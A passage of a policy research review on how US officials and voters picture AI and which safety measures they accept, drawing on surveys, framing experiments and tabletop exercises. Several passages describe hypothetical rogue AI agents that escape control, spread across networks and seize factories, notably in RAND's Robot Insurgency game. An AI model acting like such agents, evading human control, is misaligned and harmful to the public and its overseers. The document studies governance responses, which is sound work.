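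Even though the respondents were a fairly self-selected group of practitioners, their written answers showed no shared mental model of AI. Some thought language models were too error-prone for serious security work, and one would keep AI out of national security decisions entirely. Others expected superintelligence to follow quickly from artificial general intelligence, while another group thought neither concept was useful for policy.

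### Private judgement and official policy

In several places, the confidential answers conflict with what the government was doing. Hegseth's January strategy for the Pentagon puts speed first. Respondents' main worry about military AI, which 62% put in their top three, was that it would make operational decisions too fast for human commanders to handle. The strategy also makes it easier to waive tests, the safeguard respondents valued most. In November, American diplomats resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, although most of the practitioners IST surveyed supported arms control.

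On other points the respondents agreed with Hegseth. Roughly a quarter of the answers about what holds back military AI cited slow and outdated procurement. One person complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". Someone can consistently want the Pentagon to buy software faster and test it more carefully, although more careful testing will sometimes delay a purchase.

Reiner and Shanahan conclude that the national security community has largely reached the right verdict on AI but that its institutions have not acted on it. Another explanation may be that many respondents are no longer in charge. IST reports the answers of current and former officials together, and a former Biden official who dislikes Hegseth's strategy may say so just as readily in public. To show that officials privately doubt the policies they carry out, IST would have to report the answers of those still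 in government separately and, ideally, compare them with what those officials say in public.

Supporting a red line in a survey also carries no professional risk. A serving official who proposed the same rule at work might have to explain to a superior why the Pentagon should give up a capability that China could keep. So the gap between the survey and official policy may partly reflect the consequences officials face for acting on a belief, even if they are sincere in both settings.

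The press release goes further, saying that respondents showed "strong consensus" for mandatory regulation that few experts call for in public. It says 93% favoured mandatory rules on AI cyber risks, but this misdescribes the answers of the 42 people who responded to the cybersecurity section. The 93% is the total who wanted some kind of standard: 36% chose federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31% chose standards for each sector, and 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Respondents broadly supported some form of regulation but disagreed a good deal about how strict it should be.

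### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials have much less to do with military AI, but their views on regulation changed quickly between two older surveys. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

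Among the officials surveyed, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

Local officials' interests probably changed little in that year, while the AI systems they had seen or heard about changed a lot. This makes it more plausible that a new picture of AI changed what officials would accept. But the evidence for any particular frame is still weak, because Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences during the year, and they asked more about AI's effects and regulation than about what AI is. An official could have moved towards regulation after coming to fear either misuse by scammers or the technology itself.

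Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to support antitrust action, audits of hiring software and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Officials who expect the same harm can therefore disagree about the remedy because they disagree about the role of government.

These officials did not seem to have firm views on national power. They answered "don't know" most often to questions about international conflict (26%) and great-power war (24%). A majority expected more surveillance, more misinformation and weaker data security. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they were largely supporting regulation that other people would carry out.

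### Party and policy in the states

State legislators are closer to such decisions. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 with a study of state laws. They emailed the survey to 7,355 legislators as a follow-up to an earlier experiment, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied. The response rate was about 2%, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Staff could also answer for their office.

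Most respondents in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The alternative answer was that its benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it.

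Democrats and Republicans disagreed even more about autonomous weapons. Everyone first read that such weapons could improve national security and protect soldiers, but might be dangerous or cause a reckless arms race. Afterward, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Both groups had read the same description, so the difference must come from their existing attitudes.

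Jacobson and colleagues also asked whether it was more pressing to keep the United States the global leader in AI or to make sure that AI respects human rights and ethical values. This question comes closest to the national-asset claim, but they report the answers only as part of a combined analysis.

The study then follows five state laws, two of them on the same subject in Illinois:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
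|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, and get consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that let AI alone choose whom to interview must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
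| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their use of AI in pricing and report on it | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools must pause purchases of facial recognition | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. A Republican colleague disputed this, and a defence lawyer called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then argued for transparency, saying people needed to see inside the "black box". He also weakened the bill by agreeing to drop the requirement that the software be free from bias. These changes won over legislators who had rejected the argument about bias, but it is impossible to say whether the new argument or the concession persuaded them.

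Companies that sell bail insurance also had a stake in the bill, because courts can use this kind of software to release more defendants without bail. Jeff Clayton, who ran their trade association, helped draft and amend the bill and argued for transparency at the hearings. He may have been right about transparency, but his members would have gained from restricting the software regardless of the reason.

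Colorado offers a better comparison because it considered two AI bills a year apart. Insurers opposed the 2021 pricing bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and legislators split along party lines. The 2022 facial recognition bill was stricter because it included a pause, but it got more Republican votes. Six academics testified for it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Users of the technology were divided, and a representative of Colorado's police chiefs supported pausing further purchases.

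Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of success, which is a way of framing the issue through the choice of subject. In their account, putting schools and police in the same bill kept it from becoming another partisan fight about crime. However, the insurance industry was well organised and the facial recognition companies were not, which could explain much of the difference without framing.

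These laws covered fairly narrow software, and nobody proposed licensing a frontier model. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so their cases cannot show how often a partisan description stops a bill. Still, the cases are some evidence that Republican legislators will accept a pause when the subject, the witnesses and the affected businesses are favourable.

### Risks that state committees left out

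Thirty-one states have created committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports when *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed them. The paper scored how thoroughly each committee's reports, dated 2020 to 2025, discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. Across the areas, committees gave more attention to benefits. For government services, discussion of benefits earned 83% of the highest possible score, compared with 58% for risks.

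The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic:

| Risk | Share of catalogued documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
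| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |

(In their text, the researchers give 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but 13% of 18 reports is not a whole number of reports, and 16% is about three.)

The agent frame was missing from the committees' reports, and the weapon frame was rare. The Illinois committee compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which suggests something like the infrastructure frame. The Massachusetts committee used the space race as its comparison.

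But states have no armies to plan for, and many of the committees had instructions to study jobs or public services. The catalogue, by contrast, uses documents written to list AI's risks. A committee would have left out the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals if it had never heard of that risk or if it considered it a federal matter.

Some state committees made a local version of the race argument. Vermont's committee asked for immediate investment to keep the state at the forefront of a technological revolution, and recommended no new state regulations specific to AI at that time. New Jersey's committee warned that agencies should not wait until they understood generative AI better, because the learning curve was too steep. The losses these committees wanted to avoid were economic or administrative, which shows that people can make the race argument without a military rival.

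Industry was well represented in at least some of these discussions. Of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups, though this does not prove that companies wrote the recommendations. Texas's council recommended compulsory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business, and several other committees asked for human oversight. Officials can accept such measures because they worry about biased or unreliable software, without considering systems that resist control.

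### What interviews add

Interview evidence on the four frames is thin, although interviews ought to be the best way to learn about mental models because interviewers can ask officials to explain their answers. In *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with technical training who worked on AI policy in the American public and nonprofit sectors. The interviews took place before October 2023, and for this study the researchers analysed the answers to a question about which AI ethics policies the interviewees had heard of.

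Nine of the 15 officials could name a specific policy. One, who worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, hoped the agency would develop a framework for thinking about AI, apparently unaware that it had already published one. This matters when interpreting official documents, because an agency can adopt a careful description of AI that its own staff have never read.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Julia, thought AI's novelty made people less honest about its consequences. She also said that when officials in Washington don't fully understand something, they respond by banning it. The more familiar worry is that officials who don't understand AI will leave it alone. But this is one person's impression of her colleagues, and the researchers did not ask the other interviewees whether they agreed.

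Sixteen people answered IST's survey in an interview, but IST used the interviews to complete its questionnaire, so they did not fill this gap. An interviewer might learn more by starting with the Hugging Face break-in and asking each official what caused it, who could have prevented it and what would stop it from happening again. Officials who had all ticked "loss of control" in a survey might give very different answers. The interviewer could then ask whether the official would still support that remedy if China refused to adopt it.

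## Experiments on legislators and voters

Officials who picture AI differently also tend to differ in party, interests and temperament, which could explain their choices just as well. Researchers can control statistically only for the differences that have been measured.

Random assignment also balances differences between officials that researchers haven't measured. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of 1,000 officials read about AI as a weapon and which read about it as a tool, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of parties, donors and temperaments. If the first group then supports export controls more often, by a margin too large to be chance, the text must have caused the difference.

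A framing experiment measures the effect of reading one text, which may be much weaker than the effect of a mental model someone has held for years. The texts it compares also tend to differ in more than the frame. A paragraph about AI weapons may make readers think of China, and researchers then can't tell whether the weapons framing or the thought of China changed readers' minds.

### An email to every state legislator

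In late 2021, Daniel Schiff, who also did the study of congressional tweets, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with a nonpartisan AI think tank. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly choosing which of six versions each one received. The emails gave information about AI and invited the legislators to a webinar that December.

Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The emails also covered either AI's economic and geopolitical importance or its social and ethical effects. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

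Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information worked just as well. Their summary for a London School of Economics blog gives only this relative increase, which could mean a rise from 10% of legislators to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%.

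Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in the economy and China, so presenting AI as a matter of national competition did not attract noticeably more of their attention than presenting it as a matter of rights.

But a click does not show which policy a legislator supports. One legislator might open the story about China because she wants to remove rules that slow American companies, and another because he wants to keep Chinese software out of state offices. Schiff and Schiff did not measure votes or support for any safety rule, and staff may have made some of the clicks.

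The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislatures had dealt with AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond, which suggests messages have more effect on people new to the subject. Many of those legislators have probably heard a lot about AI since.

### What "27%" means

Experiments on the public have come closer to the race argument. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. About a quarter of them read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three messages:

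- The nationalist message argued for more investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control and cause a catastrophic accident. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that people could use it for good if they managed it properly.

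Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
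| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically detectable effect. It lowered agreement with more military investment by three percentage points and raised disagreement by six. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a shorter write-up from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that the message decreased agreement "by 27%", which sounds as if a much larger share of the public changed its mind.

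The 27% is the relative difference between the two groups' average scores. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and assigned the overall average to people who answered "don't know". The control group averaged about 0.61 and the war-risk group about 0.45, a difference of only about 0.16 points on a scale that spans four points.

Even this small effect may be due to chance. The war-risk and common-humanity messages described the danger in identical words, yet only the war-risk message reduced support. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war at the end of that message was more frightening, or Hawking's hopeful ending to the other offset the warning. But Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons (three messages, two questions), and at the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests have about a one in four chance of at least one false positive.

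The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. This does not show that the race argument is weak, because the control group had also read about an arms race. The experiment compared different messages about a race and did not test how people respond when they hear about one for the first time.

### Good news and bad news

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers had American adults read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, one promised personalised teaching and the other warned that students might stop learning to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The analysis included about 3,000 people, who answered on seven-point scales.

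The article about risks made people expect worse effects from AI on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life, by 0.8 points. It reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.4 points and increased support for development by 0.24, but it did not reduce support for regulation. (The published results give exactly the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks as for support for development, so one pair may be a copying error.)

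The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't remove equally hasty people from the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the two article groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which weakens the comparison with it. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and the gap in support for development between them was still about 0.9 points.

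Frightening news therefore changed what people thought of AI much more than it changed how much regulation they wanted. People who become pessimistic about AI may also distrust the government, or may already have wanted regulation. The articles also combined many harms, from surveillance to unfeeling robots, so the experiment tested the effect of bad news about AI rather than the effect of presenting AI as a tool or an agent.

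### Choosing between two sets of rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment on rules for AI, run in December 2025 with 14,239 participants from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

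The proposals varied in three ways. Each aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and read about AI's benefits and risks in each area before comparing the pairs for it.

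People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% of the time versus 44%. These figures slightly understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large.

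Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the preference was too small to be statistically significant. Americans also preferred government rules to self-regulation. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese participants preferred national ones.

Safety was about as popular in the section on warfare as in the one on the workplace. The introduction to the warfare section mentioned battlefield advantage as well as the risks, so this is some evidence that the weapon frame does not make people give up on safety. But participants might have read "people's safety against AI harms" in that section as protection from the enemy's AI, which can be a reason to build more of one's own.

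People who considered AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally supported safety most strongly. This resembles the link that matters for officials, between mental models and safety measures. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign these views at random, so this part of their study, like an ordinary survey, cannot show whether the views caused the support.

They also found that highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, but government authority more strongly. Legislators and senior officials mostly belong to this group, so the public's answers may exaggerate how strongly officials would favour safety. Nobody in the experiment had to weigh a proposal against keeping the lead over China.

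### Safety rules or the lead over China

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them.

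Yet Americans also value U.S. leadership in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House about the AI race.

These results are compatible because many people want both the lead and safety rules. If 72% of the public values the lead and 51% would choose safety rules over it, at least 23% must belong to both groups. This is only a rough illustration, because RAND surveyed adults and Change Research surveyed registered voters a year later. In a March 2025 Change Research poll, majorities of the same sample wanted to keep the lead, slow China's AI development and have stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Zhang and Dafoe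 similarly found in 2018 that people's views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China.

RAND asked how important leadership is without mentioning any trade-off, and many desirable things would score high on such a question. Change Research included a trade-off but described it vaguely. It told voters that the country might lose its lead, but not what China could then do or what the stricter rules would be. Voters might support safety more if asked about a 30-day test before release, and less if asked about Chinese cyberattacks that America could no longer stop.

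RAND also found that people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. Valuing AI as a national asset and fearing a rival therefore seem to be partly separate attitudes. An official could want American AI for its benefits without being very worried about China.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports another poll, in which guardrails on AI and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The poll measured support for each view separately, so it does not show which one people who hold both would give up.

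In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, who said the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and clear away red tape. In response, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed, and the largest group took neither side. Toscano and Stone interpret their findings as a sign that Americans are sceptical of accelerating AI, but more voters agreed with this statement than disagreed.

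The sponsors had interests in the subject, though this does not make their numbers wrong:

| Poll | What respondents judged | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules against a possible loss of the lead | Change Research, which sells access to its polling data; no outside sponsor named |
| RAND, spring 2025 | The importance of leading, at no stated cost | RAND, from operating income and philanthropic gifts |
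| Jones, March 2026 | Guardrails, copyright and leading China, as separate issues | The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI |
| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | A quotation in favour of winning and deregulation | The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed preemption |

Toscano and Stone also tested whether candidates' positions on AI could affect elections. They asked each person about a candidate who was randomly assigned a party, Republican or Democratic, and one of three positions. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, to limit state AI laws, or to speed up permits for the power plants that supply data centres. Voters of both parties favoured candidates who supported liability. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but Republican voters in the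 six states studied closely, most of them Republican, were more negative.

Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting what would change their vote. Still, their result makes Josh Hawley's call for liability weaker evidence that his view of AI overrode his interests, because the call went against his party's leaders but may have been popular with its voters.

Another of their questions bears on the difference between the tool frame and the agent frame. In response, 70% of voters said AI companies should face major fines or penalties if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% said so if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters were about equally willing to punish the company whether a person misused the AI or the system itself misbehaved.

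### An experiment on officials

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned officials different descriptions of AI and then asked them to choose among safety measures. There is little research on officials' views of AI. Hatz and colleagues, who surveyed local officials before and after ChatGPT's release, knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI.

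The closest recent work on descriptions of AI is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). From December 2022 to August 2024, the institute used short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments to test, on 8,255 people, metaphors, values and other ways of presenting AI. But the participants were members of the public, and the study aimed to find effective ways to communicate about AI's social effects.

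A better test would give every official the same facts about one incident, such as AI agents leaving a test environment and breaking into another company's servers. Only the description would vary. One group would read about a tool its operators had set up badly, another about a cyber weapon that got loose, another about a threat to networks the country depends on, and another about agents pursuing a goal of their own. A control group would read only the facts.

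The officials would then accept or refuse specific measures, such as a 30-day voluntary test, a compulsory 90-day test, incident reporting, liability, a licence and a pause. The researcher would state how much time and money each would take, and would tell a random half of each group that China had adopted the same measure. If the description matters, the group that read about agents should accept licences and pauses more often than the group that read about a tool. If the race argument matters more, the news about China should change their answers more than the description does. Officials who simply follow their party would give much the same answers whatever they read.

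The main obstacle is the small number of officials. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 for all five. Congress has only 535 members. Dividing the 129 legislative offices that answered the emailed follow-up to Schiff and Schiff's experiment into five groups would leave only about 26 in each. Asking each official to judge several incidents, each with a different description, would reduce the number needed, but the officials might then notice what the researcher was testing.

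In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a way to experiment on a small group of legislators. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random, to see how the information changed their positions. This gave him about 300 cases in which a legislator had been briefed on a bill and 900 in which the legislator had not.

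Zelizer's bills were not about AI, but a caucus could brief legislators on AI bills in the same way and vary how it describes the technology. The briefings could all be honest, because the descriptions do not contradict one another. The researcher could compare the positions on real bills of legislators who heard different descriptions.

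## Crisis exercises with current and former officials

In a crisis exercise, officials receive news of an imaginary emergency and have to agree on what the government should do. They usually learn something new partway through. Unlike most hearings and surveys, an exercise therefore lets an observer see whether the same people want different measures once they know what caused the emergency.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

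RAND runs "Day After AGI" games, in which players face a crisis involving very capable AI. According to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players need no preparation. They represent the interests of an office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

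Each game lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again and reconsider their first recommendation. Some groups also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

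A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the game then compare the notes from several runs. They look for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished the government had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that players wanted ready. The analysts do not count votes. They also include needs that players only implied, so the findings depend partly on the analysts' judgement.

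By about October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

### Who attacked Los Angeles?

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

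In all four runs the players debated who had done it, because their response depended on the answer:

- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would keep China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

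Players saw confronting China and cooperating with it as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to help track down an AI agent on networks around the world. Confronting China by mistake could alienate the government whose help mattered most.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Players in all four runs now called international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted the government to open a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any such crisis. But they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency.

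The exercise comes close to changing officials' picture of the threat without changing their interests. The players had the same jobs, parties and employers in both turns, yet they moved towards cooperation. However, they had also learned something new about the source of the attack, and the attack had become worse. Almost any government would treat a foreign state differently from runaway software. The exercise therefore supports the idea that beliefs about the source of harm affect which measures officials accept, but it does not show that describing the same event in different words would have the same effect.

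Real governments may have to decide before they know who is responsible. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes cyber crisis games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In the game about Russia, one security firm blamed Moscow with high confidence, another blamed politically motivated hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players were still ready to start retaliating, including one who said, "We should be willing to jump the gun."

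An official's mental model may matter most at this early stage. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon that China wants would probably suspect China first, while someone who worries about runaway agents would be slower to mobilise the navy. Smith and colleagues could have tested this by asking each player to name a suspect before the discussion, but they report only what the groups talked about.

### Measures for any culprit

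Players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever had attacked. They chose three:

- stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications
- isolation of data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These measures mostly fit the infrastructure frame. Officials can protect the water supply even if they cannot tell whether an attack came from China or from a rogue AI agent.

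Players in every run wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they doubted the government could do it. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their makers, many of them foreign. Two groups discussed building shutdown switches into products and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Since most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, that team might have to include AI companies.

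Once they knew about the rogue agents, players in all four runs wanted to attack them. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy robots. Some thought the danger justified it, while others warned that people might wreck machines the country would need for its recovery.

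Smith and colleagues' list of capabilities and playbooks does not include a licence for developers, a pause in training or a ban. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. So players could want more AI even while AI agents were taking over factories. These responses may have more to do with the exercise's format than with the players' view of agents, because a licence would come too late to stop an attack already under way.

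### Seventeen officials among fifty players

Smith and colleagues list the number of participants of each type in each run but give no totals; the numbers add up to 50 people. Seven were current or former senior US government officials ("principals"), ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior.

Only about a third of the players were current or former officials, and most of them played in the fourth run, which had 11 officials and no analysts. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players. In the third run, one current or former staff member played with 11 analysts.

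The most useful evidence about officials comes from findings that came up in all four runs, such as the importance of attribution and the need to work with China, because they also came up in the fourth. A theme from only one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts. For example, players in one run pointed out that rogue agents might have compromised the telephone and internet networks that governments would use to coordinate. The worry is sensible, but there is no way to tell whether a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst raised it.

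The 11 officials in the fourth run were also in one room, so their answers were not independent. One forceful participant, such as a former deputy secretary, can change what everyone else recommends, so in some ways the run is a single observation. RAND also looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it. Like the practitioners in IST's survey, they may take AI risks more seriously than their colleagues.

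### A race, a virus and a national champion

In Two Moonshots, RAND presents AI as a prize in a race. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some also wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified government data. Players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding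 with Beijing.

All the players had received the same scenario, so their disagreement must have come from something they brought with them or from the discussion. Mental models could explain it, but so could political party or career. The players disagreed partly about whether a lead in AI will last, which the race argument assumes and Abiri questions. Those who believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

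Viral Uplift belongs to the weapon frame. In this scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran the exercise ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). Players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people trying to misuse them. Yet their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a new virus whatever its origin. As in Robot Insurgency, players favoured a measure that did not depend on knowing what AI had contributed.

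A European exercise dealt more directly with national ownership. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of cabinet ministers. The three sessions had 15 to 20 officials each, far more in total than the 17 who played Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

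The officials found that acting against this national champion would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and that turning on a "strategic asset" would do political and economic harm. This suggests that the national-asset claim could weaken oversight even without a rival abroad. A minister who has praised a company and spent public money on it would be embarrassed to restrict its product.

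But public money can also strengthen oversight. Officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Shamir and colleagues note that funding and government contracts would give a state leverage to demand more information. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage.

| Scenario | Frame supplied | Measures that players favoured |
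|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Unknown attacker, then agent | Attribution, protection of infrastructure, cooperation with China |
| Two Moonshots | National asset and race | Investment and faster development, or an understanding with China |
| Viral Uplift | Weapon | Biological surveillance, monitoring of proliferation, intelligence |
| FlowGPT | Tool that criminals misuse, owned by a national champion | Independent testing, reviews of cyberdefences, agreed crisis thresholds |

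The measures participants asked for largely depend on the threat the designers chose. For example, participants facing a robot attack would have no reason to ask for virus surveillance. The scenarios also differ in almost everything else besides their frames, so the table is weak evidence that frames change decisions.

Few of these games involve serving legislators, but on 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one for members of two House committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played the US government against an AI agent that played the Chinese government and was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

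Defense One (2026) quotes one of the members, Michael McCaul, on how much destruction Anthropic's Mythos model could cause "if it's in the wrong hands". He added that China was only three to five months behind. Both remarks fit the weapon frame, as did the exercise, which cast China as the attacker. But McCaul referred to the committee's earlier briefings on Mythos, so he may have held this view before the game.

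### Four years of Intelligence Rising

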